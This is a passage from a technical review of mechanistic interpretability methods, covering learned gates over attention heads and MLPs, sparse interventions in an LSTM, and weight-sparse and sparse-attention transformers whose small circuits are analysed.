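| Pronoun | gates on connections | 40 | 12 | 0.070 |
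| Pronoun | gates at several levels | 32 | 3 | 0.337 |
| End year | gates on connections | 36 | 12 | 0.044 |
| End year | gates at several levels | 9 | 6 | 0.048 |

Gates at several levels leave far fewer components than gates on connections, but match the full model less closely on the first two tasks. The comparison of counts is somewhat unfair to gates on connections, because there a component counts as removed only if it has lost every connection. Training gates at several levels took 6 minutes and 6.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 46 minutes and 33 gigabytes for gates on connections.

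The gates on MLPs show part of the computation that a mask over heads omits. On the Mary-and-John task, training closed all the attention in layers 1, 6, 8 and 11 but kept much of their MLP sublayers. On the end-year task, it closed layers 2 to 5 completely. The paper's figures show half of the MLP sublayers closed for each task, although its text says that most are essential for the first and removable for the second. The tasks differ more in which layers keep their MLPs than in how many MLPs remain.

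Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't show which open components exchange information or in which direction. To find out what the surviving heads did in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, they had to examine where each head attended and how it changed the logits. Some of the late heads copied the right name and others suppressed the repeated one, much as in GPT-2 small, while a third group promoted the repeated name.

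### Masks that choose what to replace

A mask can also select components to change in an otherwise intact model. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, did this with an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads text one word at a time. For a hidden state $h$, they computed

$$\hat{h} = (1 - m)\, h + m\, b,$$

where $m$ is a hard concrete mask and $b$ contains learned replacement values. Training looked for a few units whose replacement would make the model prefer a plural verb to a singular one, or the reverse, and an extra term discouraged changes to its other predictions. Replacing about 5 of 1,300 units at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 88.8% of cases.

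A small mask here means that a few units are enough to change the answer, but producing it may require many others that the model needs to make sense of the sentence at all. The chosen units also varied between runs. When De Cao and colleagues replaced units at every word, the mask always included one unit that earlier work had linked to grammatical number, but it included another in only 11 of 25 runs.

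Zou and colleagues applied the same idea to attention heads. Their two 32-head masks swap head outputs between runs with and without tampering to make a model report tampering more often or less often. Both masks act only at the last position of the prompt. Unselected heads stay open, so the model can still read and answer the question.

Zou and colleagues then patched single heads and measured the drop in correct answers to find heads that affect which position the model names. In each of the three models, one or two heads in a somewhat later layer stood out, and the researchers call these router heads.

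To separate the two roles, the researchers combined the mask-selected heads' outputs from a run with tampering at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with tampering at another. The model named the position from the router heads' run in 38 to 40% of trials, and the position from the mask-selected heads' run in 3 to 5%. Making the router heads attend to a different position also tended to change the answer accordingly. But router-head outputs from a run with tampering did not fully restore the reports when the mask-selected heads had their outputs from a clean run.

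These experiments support an account in which one group of heads influences whether the model reports anything and another influences what it reports. The masks identified half of the components in this account. The evidence for the groups' different roles came from combining outputs from different runs. These roles overlap, since both groups affect how often the model makes a report. The experiments don't establish what the MLP sublayers contribute.

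### Models trained to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary models may be hard to read because training does nothing to keep them simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

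They then pruned the models for 20 simple tasks, using straight-through gates and mean ablation. Each gate controlled one neuron, one entry of a query, key or value, or one read from or write to the residual stream. At the same task loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 parts and 9 connections:

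1. In the first MLP sublayer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the second neuron's signal as its value, and copying it to the last position determines which mark the model predicts.

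This covers everything a list of heads leaves out: the connections, positions, computation and MLP. Each circuit still took a researcher about a day, including time spent removing by hand some unnecessary parts that the learned mask had kept.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average gets smaller as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment also made it put two closing brackets on a flat list. These failures are better evidence for the account than a good score from the pruned circuit, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes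 that the full model then made.

Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping circuits readable as the models grew beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) started instead with models that were already trained, GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In every head, they added a random 0-or-1 gate between each pair of token positions. Each gate opens with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$, so it depends on the text, unlike the gates in the rest of this literature on pruning heads. They then trained the models further to minimise the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. On texts of 64 tokens, only 0.2 to 0.3% of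 the links between positions remained active.

Draye and colleagues ranked heads by patching, without learned masks, on the Mary-and-John and end-year tasks. For a single sentence, the sparse models needed about a third as many heads as the ordinary ones to recover 90% of the full effect. They needed 50 to 100 times fewer connections between heads to account for 90% of the estimated effect. The main comparison of head counts replaces unused heads with zeros in the sparse models and with means in the ordinary ones, so the counts aren't strictly comparable.

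The smaller circuit explains the fine-tuned model rather than the original, a more basic limit that applies to any pruning that fine-tunes the weights. Gao and colleagues are trying to explain existing models without altering them. They train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate activations between the two before every sublayer. The predictions must stay accurate when some of the computation runs through the sparse model and the rest through the original. Gao and colleagues describe their results so far as preliminary.
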